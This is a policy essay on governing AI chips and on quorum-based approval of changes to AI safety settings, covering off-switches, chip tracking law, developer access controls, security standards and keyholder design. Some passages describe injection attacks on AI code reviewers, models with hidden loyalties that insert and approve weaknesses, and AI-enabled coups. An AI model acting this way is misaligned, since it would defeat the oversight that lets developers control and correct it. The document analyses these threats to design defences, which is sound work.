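Whoever can withhold licences can punish a company or country for reasons unrelated to safety. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could also help governments spy on citizens and suppress legitimate activities. Aarne and Petrie reply that the rules should apply only to specialised AI chips and that changes should need the consent of several states. For licences, they suggest accepting a signature from any one of the major states, so a chip would stop working only if all of them agreed to withhold their signatures.

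If states A, B and C can each issue licences alone, A and B cannot unfairly shut down C's chips by withholding theirs. But C can also keep its chips running when it uses them to break the rules. Requiring signatures from a quorum of states guards against this, though it leaves chip owners less protected from unfair shutdowns.

An off-switch also gives attackers a new target, because destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable all the chips that depend on them. Petrie proposes backups in different countries, hardware security modules, and licences that last for days so that a broken connection doesn't stop a data centre at once. Longer licences would give owners more time to deal with an outage, but would also let a thief use stolen chips for longer.

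### Location tracking and the dispute over kill switches

By late 2026, neither design was close to general use. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power consumption, which can help identify the type of work the chip is doing, but the prototype doesn't provide a sealed enclosure or a voting rule. They estimated in 2025 that a working version for leading AI chips would require a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Petrie's paper on off-switches describes a design rather than a finished chip.

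Lawmakers have concentrated on the simpler goal of finding out where chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that researchers have demonstrated on H100 chips. A server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip returns a signed proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key it signs with.

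US Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would have required location verification within 180 days. It would also have ordered a study of further measures, including protection against tampering and checks on what chips compute, which the government could later make compulsory.

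This study became part of a dispute over kill switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory tracking would give attackers new ways into the systems that depend on these chips, and that the study could lead to deliberate slowdowns or a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location checks protect privacy and would let American companies export more chips. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a chip can respond to a location request without anyone being able to turn it off. However, a law that allows further mechanisms could later add that power.

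The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Accounts of its contents differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, citing the House committee on China, says the bill requires location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the bill does not force companies to include location tracking or remote shutdown, and that existing security practices could count toward compliance.

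In November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that bill. Under the act, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so a company could probably comply without building a new lock into its chips. One department of one government would also hold the authority, whereas flexHEG is meant to let rival states share control.

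Nvidia changed its position during the debate. The company and others in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland reports that in the week congressional leaders agreed on the act, Nvidia announced it would require foreign neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing power) to install Fleet Intelligence, a program that can show US government auditors where the chips are. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it gives little indication of whether Nvidia would accept an off-switch. Foreign governments that distrust the United States are also unlikely to regard American tracking software as neutral.

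## How AI developers and security standards handle changes today

No agreement between states enforces rules on AI chips yet, so the protection of safety settings depends on each developer's own procedures and on a few standards and laws. Many of these procedures cover who may read or copy a model's weights rather than who must approve a change to a safety setting. In the running example, an engineer can raise the filter threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 without opening the weights, so restricting access to the weights doesn't prevent the change. A thief who copies the weights can run the copy without a filter, without altering anything on the company's servers.

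### Anthropic's rules for access and for changes

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, including both controls, that the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Automatic expiry would have prevented the theft at Ronin, where an old permission gave the attacker the fifth signature.

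The strength of such a two-party rule depends on how many employees can approve each other's requests. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any given account and needs two of them. By the binomial formula, the attacker's chance of success is about 0.1% with five eligible employees and almost 9% with 50. A company that adds approvers for convenience therefore weakens the rule, even though every request still needs two people.

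Anthropic describes controls on changes to the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, particular teams own the most critical parts, and every commit (a recorded change to the code) must carry a digital signature. The signature shows whose key signed the change, but not that anyone else approved it. The additional reviews are closer to n-of-m approval, though Anthropic doesn't give the number of reviewers. These reviews would help protect a filter threshold stored in one of the repositories, but might not cover one stored in a separate settings service.

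Anthropic also requires outside companies that host its models to have code review by several people, integrity checks and approval controls for model deployments. Its rules on changes therefore cover machines it doesn't own.

Anthropic can exempt vetted customers from parts of the filter if they have an established relationship with the company, basic security measures and a record of following its usage policy. It also reserves the right to switch off all the protections if it concludes that a model doesn't need them. Either decision could matter more than a new threshold, so a manifest should list every exemption with an expiry date.

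Anthropic deliberately leaves states and "sophisticated insiders" out of the scope of its safeguards. It defines sophisticated insiders as people who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. These are the people who use the two-party rule. The rule can still stop a thief who has stolen one of their accounts, but Anthropic does not claim that its safeguards as a whole would stop such an employee from stealing the weights. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said it would keep improving protection against more sophisticated insiders.

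Anthropic (2026) revised the underlying policy in February 2026. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it calls these goals nonbinding. One goal is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. Such records could reveal an unapproved change only after it was made, whereas a server that rejects unsigned manifests would prevent it.

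### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI published a similar rule in 2024. It requires several people to approve access to the storage that holds sensitive research weights, and the approval is likewise for reading or copying them.

Google uses a general system called Binary Authorization for Borg to control changes to its software. Borg is the program that distributes work across Google's servers. Before a job starts, the system can check that somebody reviewed the job's code and that Google's own build process produced the program from that code. A similar check would suit a signed manifest, because it happens just before the software runs and doesn't rely on engineers having followed the review process.

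xAI's promise after the May 2025 incident, that no employee would be able to modify Grok's prompt without review, concerns changes to a safety setting in the narrow sense. Many companies could adopt such a rule quickly. However, xAI already had a review process when somebody got around it, so a promise of review is worth little unless the servers enforce it.

### RAND's levels and the SL5 draft

RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels for AI developers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers mapped 38 ways of attacking the weights and estimated how feasible each was. A company at level 1 can resist amateurs, one at level 3 can resist cybercrime groups or insiders, and one at level 5 can resist the world's most capable states.

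These definitions come partly from *Security*, a talk by a leader of the SL5 Task Force, published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker thought most frontier developers were finishing level 2 or moving towards level 3, and a few might have begun some level 4 measures. This is one person's impression, and the companies don't publish their levels. Because RAND concentrated on theft of the weights, a company could reach a high level and still let one engineer loosen its filter.

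The task force, a non-profit project, is trying to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security for their contributions, but this doesn't mean either company has adopted it.

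Thiergart and colleagues build on dual authorisation, a NIST control that requires two authorised people to approve a command. Each organisation chooses which commands need this. The draft emphasises operations on the most capable models and on the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, one of the two people must hold the highest of five internal clearances. The organisation can enforce dual authorisation by splitting a key between people or, less securely, by collecting approvals in software.

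A safety setting should also require more than two approvers to protect against such an attacker. With the earlier illustrative figures for five keyholders, requiring a third approval cuts the risk of wrongful approval by a factor of almost 20. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, but this helps only if the new approvers are as trustworthy as those they replace.

The draft's rules on integrity are stricter. Servers with direct access to the weights sit in isolated networks called weight enclaves. Nobody may write code interactively there, and every program must pass tests and carry a signature before it runs. The AI accelerators must check these signatures and keep their own keys in protected hardware that the host computer can't read. The draft requires traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, that both meet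 level 3 of FIPS 140-3. For other uses of cryptography, it refers to existing government standards.

The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world, so a public chat service couldn't run inside it. It is intended for a company that uses its best models mainly for its own research. The strictest rules would therefore not apply to the filter in the running example, which is part of a service with millions of outside users. A company could still apply dual authorisation to the filter by adding "raise the threshold" to its list of restricted commands.

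### NIST, ETSI and RAND's baseline controls

In a July 2026 NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) recommend a technical mechanism that requires a person's final approval for critical actions. Their main example is releasing a model to users, where someone should first check the permissions, version and approvals. They are concerned about accidents as well as attacks, because a company with weak controls can release the wrong model by mistake.

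Guo and Tomlinson do not specify how many people must approve a change, so one person could be enough. They recommend TEEs and a hardware root of trust, a fixed security component that verifies software before it runs and protects keys. They also warn that AI agents have become insiders because the agents act on their own.

The European standards body ETSI describes its *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) as a security baseline for the computers that train and run models. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the specification prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have unlimited rights on a machine. It also calls for secure boot, decryption tied to particular hardware, and logs that nobody can alter or delete.

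The ETSI specification also provides for a "Model Bill of Materials", a verifiable record of how a company developed and trained a model. That record could supply part of the evidence package that approvers need before they sign new weights.

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends that only authorised users be able to start or modify a model's training. It also recommends backups that nobody can change, especially for logs. Restricting access to training reduces the number of people who could make a harmful change, but each authorised user can still act alone.

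| Source | Approval to read or copy weights | Approval to make changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A second party approves; access expires | Extra reviews for some code changes | Company's own rules |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Two people, one with the highest clearance | Two people for commands the organisation chooses; signed code in weight enclaves | Voluntary draft |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Continuous checks on every user and device | A person's final approval before a model's release | Draft, voluntary for private companies |
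| Help Net Security on ETSI's specification | Authorised users only; decryption tied to hardware | Secure boot and integrity checks | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| RAND | Limited by role | Only authorised users may modify training | Advice |

Companies also hold general security certificates, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, both of which Anthropic lists. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where the assumptions behind such standards fail when companies apply them to AI. A customer who wants to know whether one person can change a filter should ask the company directly rather than rely on a certificate.

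### Which rules are binding

None of the documents in the table is a law, but the NIST draft could become binding on some companies through contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that federal contractors already have to follow earlier NIST publications that began as guidance. The comment period for the draft ended on 25 September 2026, and the requirements may still change.

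California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. This requirement covers tampering as well as theft, but the law lets developers choose their own controls. It also does not cover safety settings that are separate from the weights, such as a filter threshold.

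In the European Union, the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can follow the voluntary EU code of practice to show compliance, but those that don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirement. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Anthropic counts the code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the first government measures to require published frameworks for catastrophic risks. Outsiders can hold a company to the commitments it publishes, but those may include very little about who approves a new threshold.

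### Prompts and filters that change often

A quorum can easily review every system prompt update. The Future of Life Institute counted three published updates for each of two Anthropic models. At that rate, three keyholders who each spend 15 minutes on an update would spend just over two hours in total per model. A company with a dozen products would need about 27 hours, less than one working week for one person.

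Filters are harder because Anthropic has to respond to attackers. It aims to strengthen its filters against newly discovered jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) within days to weeks, by training a new version on many generated examples that resemble the attack. Each update replaces the filter's weights, so the new version may let through answers that the old one blocked, even at the same threshold.

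Servers therefore can't use the threshold to classify a filter update as safe. The company could instead test the old and new filters on the same 1,000 dangerous answers. If the new filter blocks everything the old one blocked and also stops the new attack, two keyholders could approve it the same day. If it lets through even one answer that the old filter blocked, the update should go to the full quorum. Part of the test set must stay secret from the team that trains the filter, or the team could tune the filter to pass.

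Tool permissions create far more work. If a large company makes 200 permission changes a day and three people spend five minutes on each, human review takes 50 hours a day, the work of more than six full-time employees. If software instead checks every change against a policy that the quorum has approved, and sends only 2% to one person for a 15-minute review, human review takes one hour a day.

### Approvers who click through

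Approvers who see too many requests stop reading them, and adding more approvers may not help. Suppose a careful approver misses 10% of bad changes and a tired one misses 70%. If all three members of a quorum have to notice nothing for a bad change to pass, three tired approvers let through

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

of bad changes, more than three times as many as one careful approver. Three careful approvers would let through only 0.1%. These figures are illustrative, and they assume that the approvers judge independently. In practice, each may assume that the others have checked, which makes the result worse.

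A company can measure how often its keyholders approve requests they should reject by planting such requests. For example, a planted request's summary might describe only a change to a prompt's wording, while its manifest also raises the threshold. If keyholders stop 17 of 20 planted requests, they miss 15%. The company must give the servers the hash of each planted request beforehand, so that the servers reject it even if a quorum signs it.

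Anthropic asks employees to give a reason for access to weights, which at least gives the second party something to question. A request to change a setting should show the old value, the new value and the expected effect on one screen. The approver should have to type the new value rather than click a button, because typing "0.80" takes two seconds and is hard to do without noticing the number. Retyping a long prompt is impractical, so the screen should highlight every altered sentence instead.

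A limit on requests may be the most effective remedy. If keyholders receive more than, say, five a week, the company should move some routine changes to an automatic check so that review quality doesn't decline. Keyholders also need protected time for reviews, because engineers who are judged only by how fast they release products will rush their approvals.

### Emergency overrides

In text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST tells organisations to consider the risks of two-person rules when public safety depends on an immediate response. Most urgent changes to an AI system's safety settings make it stricter, so they need few signatures.

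Loosening a setting in a hurry is more dangerous. Suppose a faulty update makes the filter block almost every question about chemistry, and thousands of students and hospital staff complain. An engineer under pressure may want to raise the threshold to 0.99 until the filter is fixed. That would restore the service but remove nearly all protection. An attacker could cause such an outage to provoke this reaction.

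An emergency override should be able to restore only settings that a full quorum has already approved. The rollback counter blocks old version numbers, so the emergency team has to reissue the old contents under a new one. Code in the HSM can compare the new manifest's hashes and values with those of the earlier manifest and refuse any difference except the version number and expiry date. It should also refuse manifests that the company has withdrawn for safety reasons, because otherwise an attacker could use the override to bring back manifest 42.

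Two people from an on-call list could authorise an emergency override, and the system should alert all keyholders at once. The override should end after a few hours unless the quorum confirms it. Twenty day-long overrides a year would keep the service on emergency settings for 5.5% of the time. A four-hour limit would reduce this to about 0.9%.

Companies need to count how often staff bypass their controls. Google's cloud customers can use a version of its authorisation check that includes an emergency override and logs each use. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its own controls as future work, along with better measuring how quickly staff resolve them. This admission is useful because an approval rule with many open exceptions can look complete on paper while ordinary work goes around it. If a team uses the override every week, the company should find out why the normal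 process is too slow.

### AI systems that write or review changes

AI systems now take part in approvals as well. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. In particular, Claude helps re-review minor updates to changes that people have already approved, so reviewers don't have to read the same long text twice. A model also doesn't get bored by repetitive requests.

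Small updates can also hide significant changes. Someone could get approval for a harmless change to the filter's configuration and then add a "minor" edit that raises a safety setting from 0.50 to 0.80. This edit changes only one character, so the process should sort changes by what they affect, not by their size. Any edit to a safety setting after approval should cancel the signatures, which a signed manifest does automatically.

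An attacker can also target the AI reviewer itself. Thiergart and colleagues warn of code that contains inputs designed to mislead it. For instance, an attacker could write in a code comment that the security team has already approved the change. A model might act on this comment even though a person would probably find it odd. The draft requires companies to screen outside data for such content but acknowledges that the best available methods don't work well enough against skilled attackers.

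If the same model writes a change and reviews it, both steps can fail for the same reason. A hidden loyalty could lead the model to insert a weakness and then approve it. Even without an attacker, a model may misunderstand an instruction in the same way both times, as OpenAI's agents might have done if asked to review their own changes to the monitoring system. All copies of one model should therefore count as a single reviewer toward a quorum.

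In the safest arrangement, an AI reviewer can send a change back or ask for another person to look at it, but its approval never replaces a signature. A model that raises too many objections wastes time, which is usually a smaller problem than a bad approval. Keyholders also need signing devices that require a physical touch, so that an agent running on a keyholder's laptop can prepare a request but can't sign it.

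Research teams need more freedom than this for AI-written experiments, since they may want a model to run hundreds a day. Thiergart and colleagues allow model-written code to run without full human review in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, but only tested and signed code can run inside them. An AI developer could separate its public service in the same way, by letting agents edit settings freely on a test system that has no real users and no access to the signing key. Thiergart and colleagues' current draft doesn't yet include protections specifically against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, so a company that relies heavily on agents would have to add its own.

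### Four tiers of change

A company can combine these rules by sorting changes according to the harm that a wrong approval could do. For a company with five keyholders, the tiers could look like this:

| Tier | Typical changes | Approval | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine | Tool permissions within an approved policy | Automatic check; one person reviews the exceptions | At once |
| 2. Stricter or restored | A lower filter threshold; a withdrawn tool; a filter update that passes the comparison test | Two keyholders | At once |
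| 3. Looser or unclear | A higher threshold; a new system prompt; a new permission policy; conditions for customer exemptions | Three keyholders with an evidence package | After 24 hours |
| 4. Fundamental | New weights; the list of keyholders; the code that checks signatures | Four keyholders; independent tests for weights | After 24 hours, with a limited first release |

Requiring four of five keyholders makes a lockout fairly likely, at about 8% with the earlier figures. That risk is acceptable in tier 4 because the company can usually postpone a new model by a day, but the requirement would be a poor rule for urgent corrections. When a change fits two tiers, the stricter one should apply. For example, a manifest that lowers the threshold and contains a new prompt belongs in tier 3, because otherwise engineers could attach risky changes to harmless ones.

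The servers should work out the tier by comparing the new manifest with the current one. If the person who requests a change chooses its tier, a tired approver may accept that choice without checking it.

Raising the filter threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 belongs in tier 3. Three keyholders would study the evidence package and have to type the new value before signing. Anyone who received the alert would then have 24 hours to object. If the keyholders signed manifest 42 and a problem appeared later, two keyholders could restore the threshold of 0.50 within minutes through manifest 43, a tier 2 change.

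## Who should hold the keys, and who can overrule them

If all five keyholders are employees, a 3-of-5 rule stops any two of them from loosening the filter. It does little to stop the chief executive, who can dismiss all five and so doesn't need a key. Complaining that the release is late and transferring the two keyholders who object would be enough, because their replacements would conclude that they could be transferred for objecting too.

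*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) names the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with advanced AI. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to one person. A chief executive could also order such systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the models they helped build.

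This argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. If it is right, a quorum of employees will become a weaker safeguard over time. Keyholders can resist an order partly because the company needs their work, and they will have less bargaining power if a model can do it.

Forethought recommends security that protects against even the most senior insiders. Several people would have to approve access to any model that lacks guardrails, different human teams would control different stages of development, and more than one person would review all the code. Staff would hash the weights immediately after training and keep the hash in several secure places. Forethought also recommends a strong independent board, auditors with access to the model's internals and training data, and contracts that let a government veto especially dangerous projects.

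The three researchers admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these checks on the way to seizing power, but they argue that no one person can remove government oversight, and that other checks are harder to abolish if they impose little burden and people understand the reasons for them. The admission seems right for any check that exists only inside the company, since an executive can end a review rule with a memo. A signature check is more durable when someone the executive can't dismiss holds a key, because removing the check also requires a quorum.

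### Five kinds of keyholder

The ratings below are rough judgements, and a particular person or body may do better or worse.

| Keyholder | Who appoints and removes them | Independence from the chief executive | Competence to judge a change | Speed | Who could compel a signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | The company's managers | Low | High | Minutes | The employer; the home government |
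| Board members | Shareholders or a trust | Depends on who elects them | Mostly general | Hours to days | The home government |
| External auditor | The company, by contract | Moderate | Uneven | Hours to days | The government where the auditor works |
| Regulator | The government | High | Uneven | Days to weeks | Its own government |
| Foreign partner | A foreign government or institute | High | Uneven | Days | The foreign government |

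Staff understand the settings best and can respond at night, so a company would find it hard to do without them as keyholders. Board members have more standing to refuse a request but may need help interpreting a filter test. Anthropic's board, for example, has a safety and risk committee made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

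External auditors are scarce. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the Illinois audit law describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. An auditor that holds a key also has a conflict of interest, because a firm that approved a new threshold has a reason to find nothing wrong with it in a later audit. California's AB 1405 forbids AI auditors to evaluate their own earlier work, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. A company that wants an auditor among its keyholders should therefore hire a different firm for the audit.

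Regulators already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that they could eventually do the same for the largest training runs and for the release of risky models. Belfield expects only a few companies to start such runs, each once or twice a year. A regulator could review new weights at that pace, but would probably be too slow to review a filter that the company retrains within days of a new attack.

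A foreign partner is useful mainly because the company's own government can't easily order it to sign. Belfield goes much further and proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project, which he thinks would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single company or state. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. Giving one key to an allied country's AI safety institute would require far less, perhaps only a contract and a security clearance. The home government could still order the company to remove the signature check from its servers, but it would be harder to do this secretly.

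A reasonable set of five key holders would be two employees, a director, an outside expert firm and a foreign or public body. The two employees can act quickly in an emergency, but they can't loosen any safety setting without approval from someone outside management.

### Counting keys by appointer

If the chief executive chose the director and also hires the expert firm, four of the five keyholders in that set owe their positions to one person. The earlier limit on shared risks applies to appointments too, so under a 3-of-5 rule, nobody should be able to appoint or remove more than two keyholders.

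It can be hard to tell who controls an appointment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, whom Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as insulated from any financial interest in the company. The company's prospectus for its planned stock-market listing gives the trust the power to elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, so it has to act through the directors it elects.

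The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds because, in practice, the trust needs the founders' cooperation to fill the seat that gives it that majority. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors by itself, and other shareholders elect three more in votes where the seven founders hold a majority. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but a nominating committee must approve that person's appointment or removal, and the founders will probably control the committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic's president, a founder and the chief executive's sister, will sit on it.

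Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. So if Anthropic gave keys to its directors, only the three whom the trust alone elects should count as independent of the founders. The seventh director should count as the founders', because a safety limit should be designed for the worse case.

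### Who controls the list

The servers identify keyholders only by a list of public keys, so anyone who can change the list can replace keyholders who would refuse a request with ones who would approve it. The tiers described earlier require approval from four of five keyholders and a 24-hour wait for such a change. These requirements are enough protection against a thief, but they don't specify what happens when an executive dismisses a keyholder.

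The rule for loosening a setting should not be a majority of whichever keyholders remain. With five keyholders, a majority is three, but it falls to two after two dismissals and to one after four, so an executive could reduce the quorum to a single loyal employee without appointing anybody. If the rule always requires three signatures, dismissals make it harder to loosen a setting, because after two of the five are gone, all three who remain must agree.

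A dismissal should therefore cancel the key at once but leave n at three. Filling the vacancy should take longer, with the new key becoming valid after, say, 30 days. Each appointing body can fill only its own seats, one at a time. The other keyholders sign to confirm that the appointment followed the rules, and the dismissed keyholder gets an alert and can object. The delay makes lockout more likely for a month, which is acceptable unless dismissals are frequent.

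Keyholders could instead choose their own successors, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says Anthropic's trustees do. This protects them from the executive, but it leaves nobody able to correct a group that has gone wrong. loops adds that the trust agreement isn't public and can only presume that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust. A company may have good reasons to keep its filter settings secret, but it has much less reason to hide the rules for replacing keyholders. It could publish those rules with the hash of each new list.

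### One key to tighten, three to loosen

In the four-tier scheme, two keyholders can already tighten a filter at once, while loosening it takes three and a day's wait. An asymmetric rule goes further and lets each keyholder act alone for a short time:

- Any one keyholder can tighten a setting or halt a service at once, for a limited time.
- Two keyholders can make a tighter setting last.
- Three keyholders must agree to loosen a setting, and the change takes effect only after a fixed delay.

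To make this work, a single keyholder signs a short tightening order, separate from the manifest. The servers then apply

threshold in force = the lower of the manifest's threshold and the order's threshold

When the order lapses, the threshold in the manifest applies again without new signatures, because a full quorum has already approved it.

Suppose three keyholders sign manifest 42 at 9 a.m. on Monday, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80. The servers wait until Tuesday morning to apply it. Before then, the outside firm's keyholder, who didn't sign, reads the test results in the evidence package and objects. The objection delays the change by three more days, and the quorum must read the reasons and sign again. The objection can't block the change permanently, since that would give every keyholder a veto over loosening, as a 5-of-5 rule would.

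If the three sign again, the new threshold takes effect on Friday morning. On Saturday, an employee on call sees the filter letting through answers it should have stopped and orders a threshold of 0.50. The servers apply it within minutes. The order expires after 24 hours. Before it does, a second keyholder agrees, and the two sign manifest 43.

A delay before a change takes effect also helps keyholders who sign under pressure. A keyholder who gives in to the chief executive can tell a director while the old safety threshold is still in force.

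### False alarms, sabotage and harmful caution

Giving five people the power to act alone means that one of them will sooner or later use it by mistake. If each keyholder has a 1% chance per month of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

The disruption depends on what the keyholder did. With the earlier illustrative figures, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 for a day would wrongly refuse about 30,000 of ten million conversations. A complete halt that day would stop all ten million. One keyholder could reasonably tighten the filter for a day, but should need somebody else's agreement to halt the whole service for more than an hour or so. Even an hour's halt would interrupt more than 400,000 conversations.

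A saboteur needs only one key, and in the earlier example the risk under a 1-of-5 rule was about 23% a year. A thief who could renew a single-key order every day could keep the service down indefinitely, and a keyholder who had lost the vote on manifest 42 could keep the threshold at 0.50 the same way. So each keyholder should get only one such order every 30 days, and any three keyholders should be able to cancel it early. A single-key order should also be limited in how low it can set the threshold, since a threshold of 0 blocks every answer and amounts to a halt.

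Caution can also harm people directly. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents may keep a doctor from getting answers while treating a poisoned patient. Stopping an agent while it is moving a hospital's records could leave both the old and new systems incomplete, so a halt should let running tasks reach a safe stopping point. Services that people rely on in emergencies need a fallback that doesn't depend on the model.

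Some changes look stricter than they are. For example, withdrawing an agent's permission to write to a log limits its abilities but also hides its actions. The company has to decide in advance which direction counts as tighter for each setting and send all other changes to the full quorum, as it already does with changes to system prompts and weights.

### The case against strong locks

A lock preserves bad settings as well as good ones. If 0.50 was too strict from the start, every day of waiting causes another 30,000 wrong refusals. A day's delay is bearable, but disagreement can last for years, because any three of the five keyholders can prevent loosening by refusing to sign. Over time, the asymmetric rule will probably make the service stricter than most of its keyholders want. This is a milder form of the ratchet among states. An emergency override doesn't solve the problem, since it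 can restore only settings that a quorum has approved before.

The objection about values is harder to answer. A filter for chemical weapons has a fairly clear purpose, but a system prompt also affects how a model talks about politics, religion or sex. Some readers saw xAI's instruction to Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as a loosening, while others saw it as a correction. Five keyholders with similar backgrounds could lock in their own answers to such questions for hundreds of millions of users. Worse, a lock that can stop a bad executive would also protect one who already controls the quorum, because nobody else could change the settings.

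One remedy is to give the locks an end date. Keyholders can serve fixed terms that don't all end in the same year. Every six months, they can review each setting using figures for both wrong refusals and dangerous answers, and write down why they want to keep it. But the settings should never loosen by default when a manifest expires, or an attacker could loosen the filter just by keeping the keyholders from meeting.

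A board could settle lasting disputes. For example, five of seven directors might be able to order a looser setting after two weeks' notice to all keyholders. On a board like the one HeadTopics describes, with three directors from the trust, three from the shareholders and one from both sides, any five would include somebody from each side. The company could then resolve a deadlock without returning control to the chief executive. The directors would need their own keys on the servers' list, with the same protection as the others.

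A court could also hear a complaint from users or the company and order the keyholders to sign. The court shouldn't have its own key, because it can act through the existing keyholders and another key could be stolen. The drawback of choosing a keyholder in another country, whom the home government can't compel, is that they might ignore the order. For contested political wording, it may be wiser to leave the setting out of the strict tiers and publish it so that critics can dispute it.

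Shared approval can also leave nobody responsible. After an accident, each signer can blame the other two, and the chief executive can blame the quorum. As well as requiring separate signatures, the company should name one executive to propose each change and answer for its effects. Every signer should also have to give a reason in their own words, since an approval that just says "looks fine" would embarrass the signer if it were read out in court.

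### What the accord and the audit laws give outsiders

So far, US law and policy give outsiders some knowledge of how developers control their models but hardly any power over individual changes.

In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI developers and suppliers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both.

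The auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", which is a weak test if the company intended something unwise. Under the accord, a developer could raise its filter threshold to 0.80, and the auditor could truthfully confirm that the filter blocks answers at 0.80. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor sets a single testing method. The developer's board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems. The committee comes closest to having power over a change, but it acts on reports rather than approving changes beforehand.

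The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the end of January. The deadlines make compliance easier to check, but the accord remains nonbinding.

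Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, a frontier model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, as DLA Piper (2026) and other law firms have explained. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

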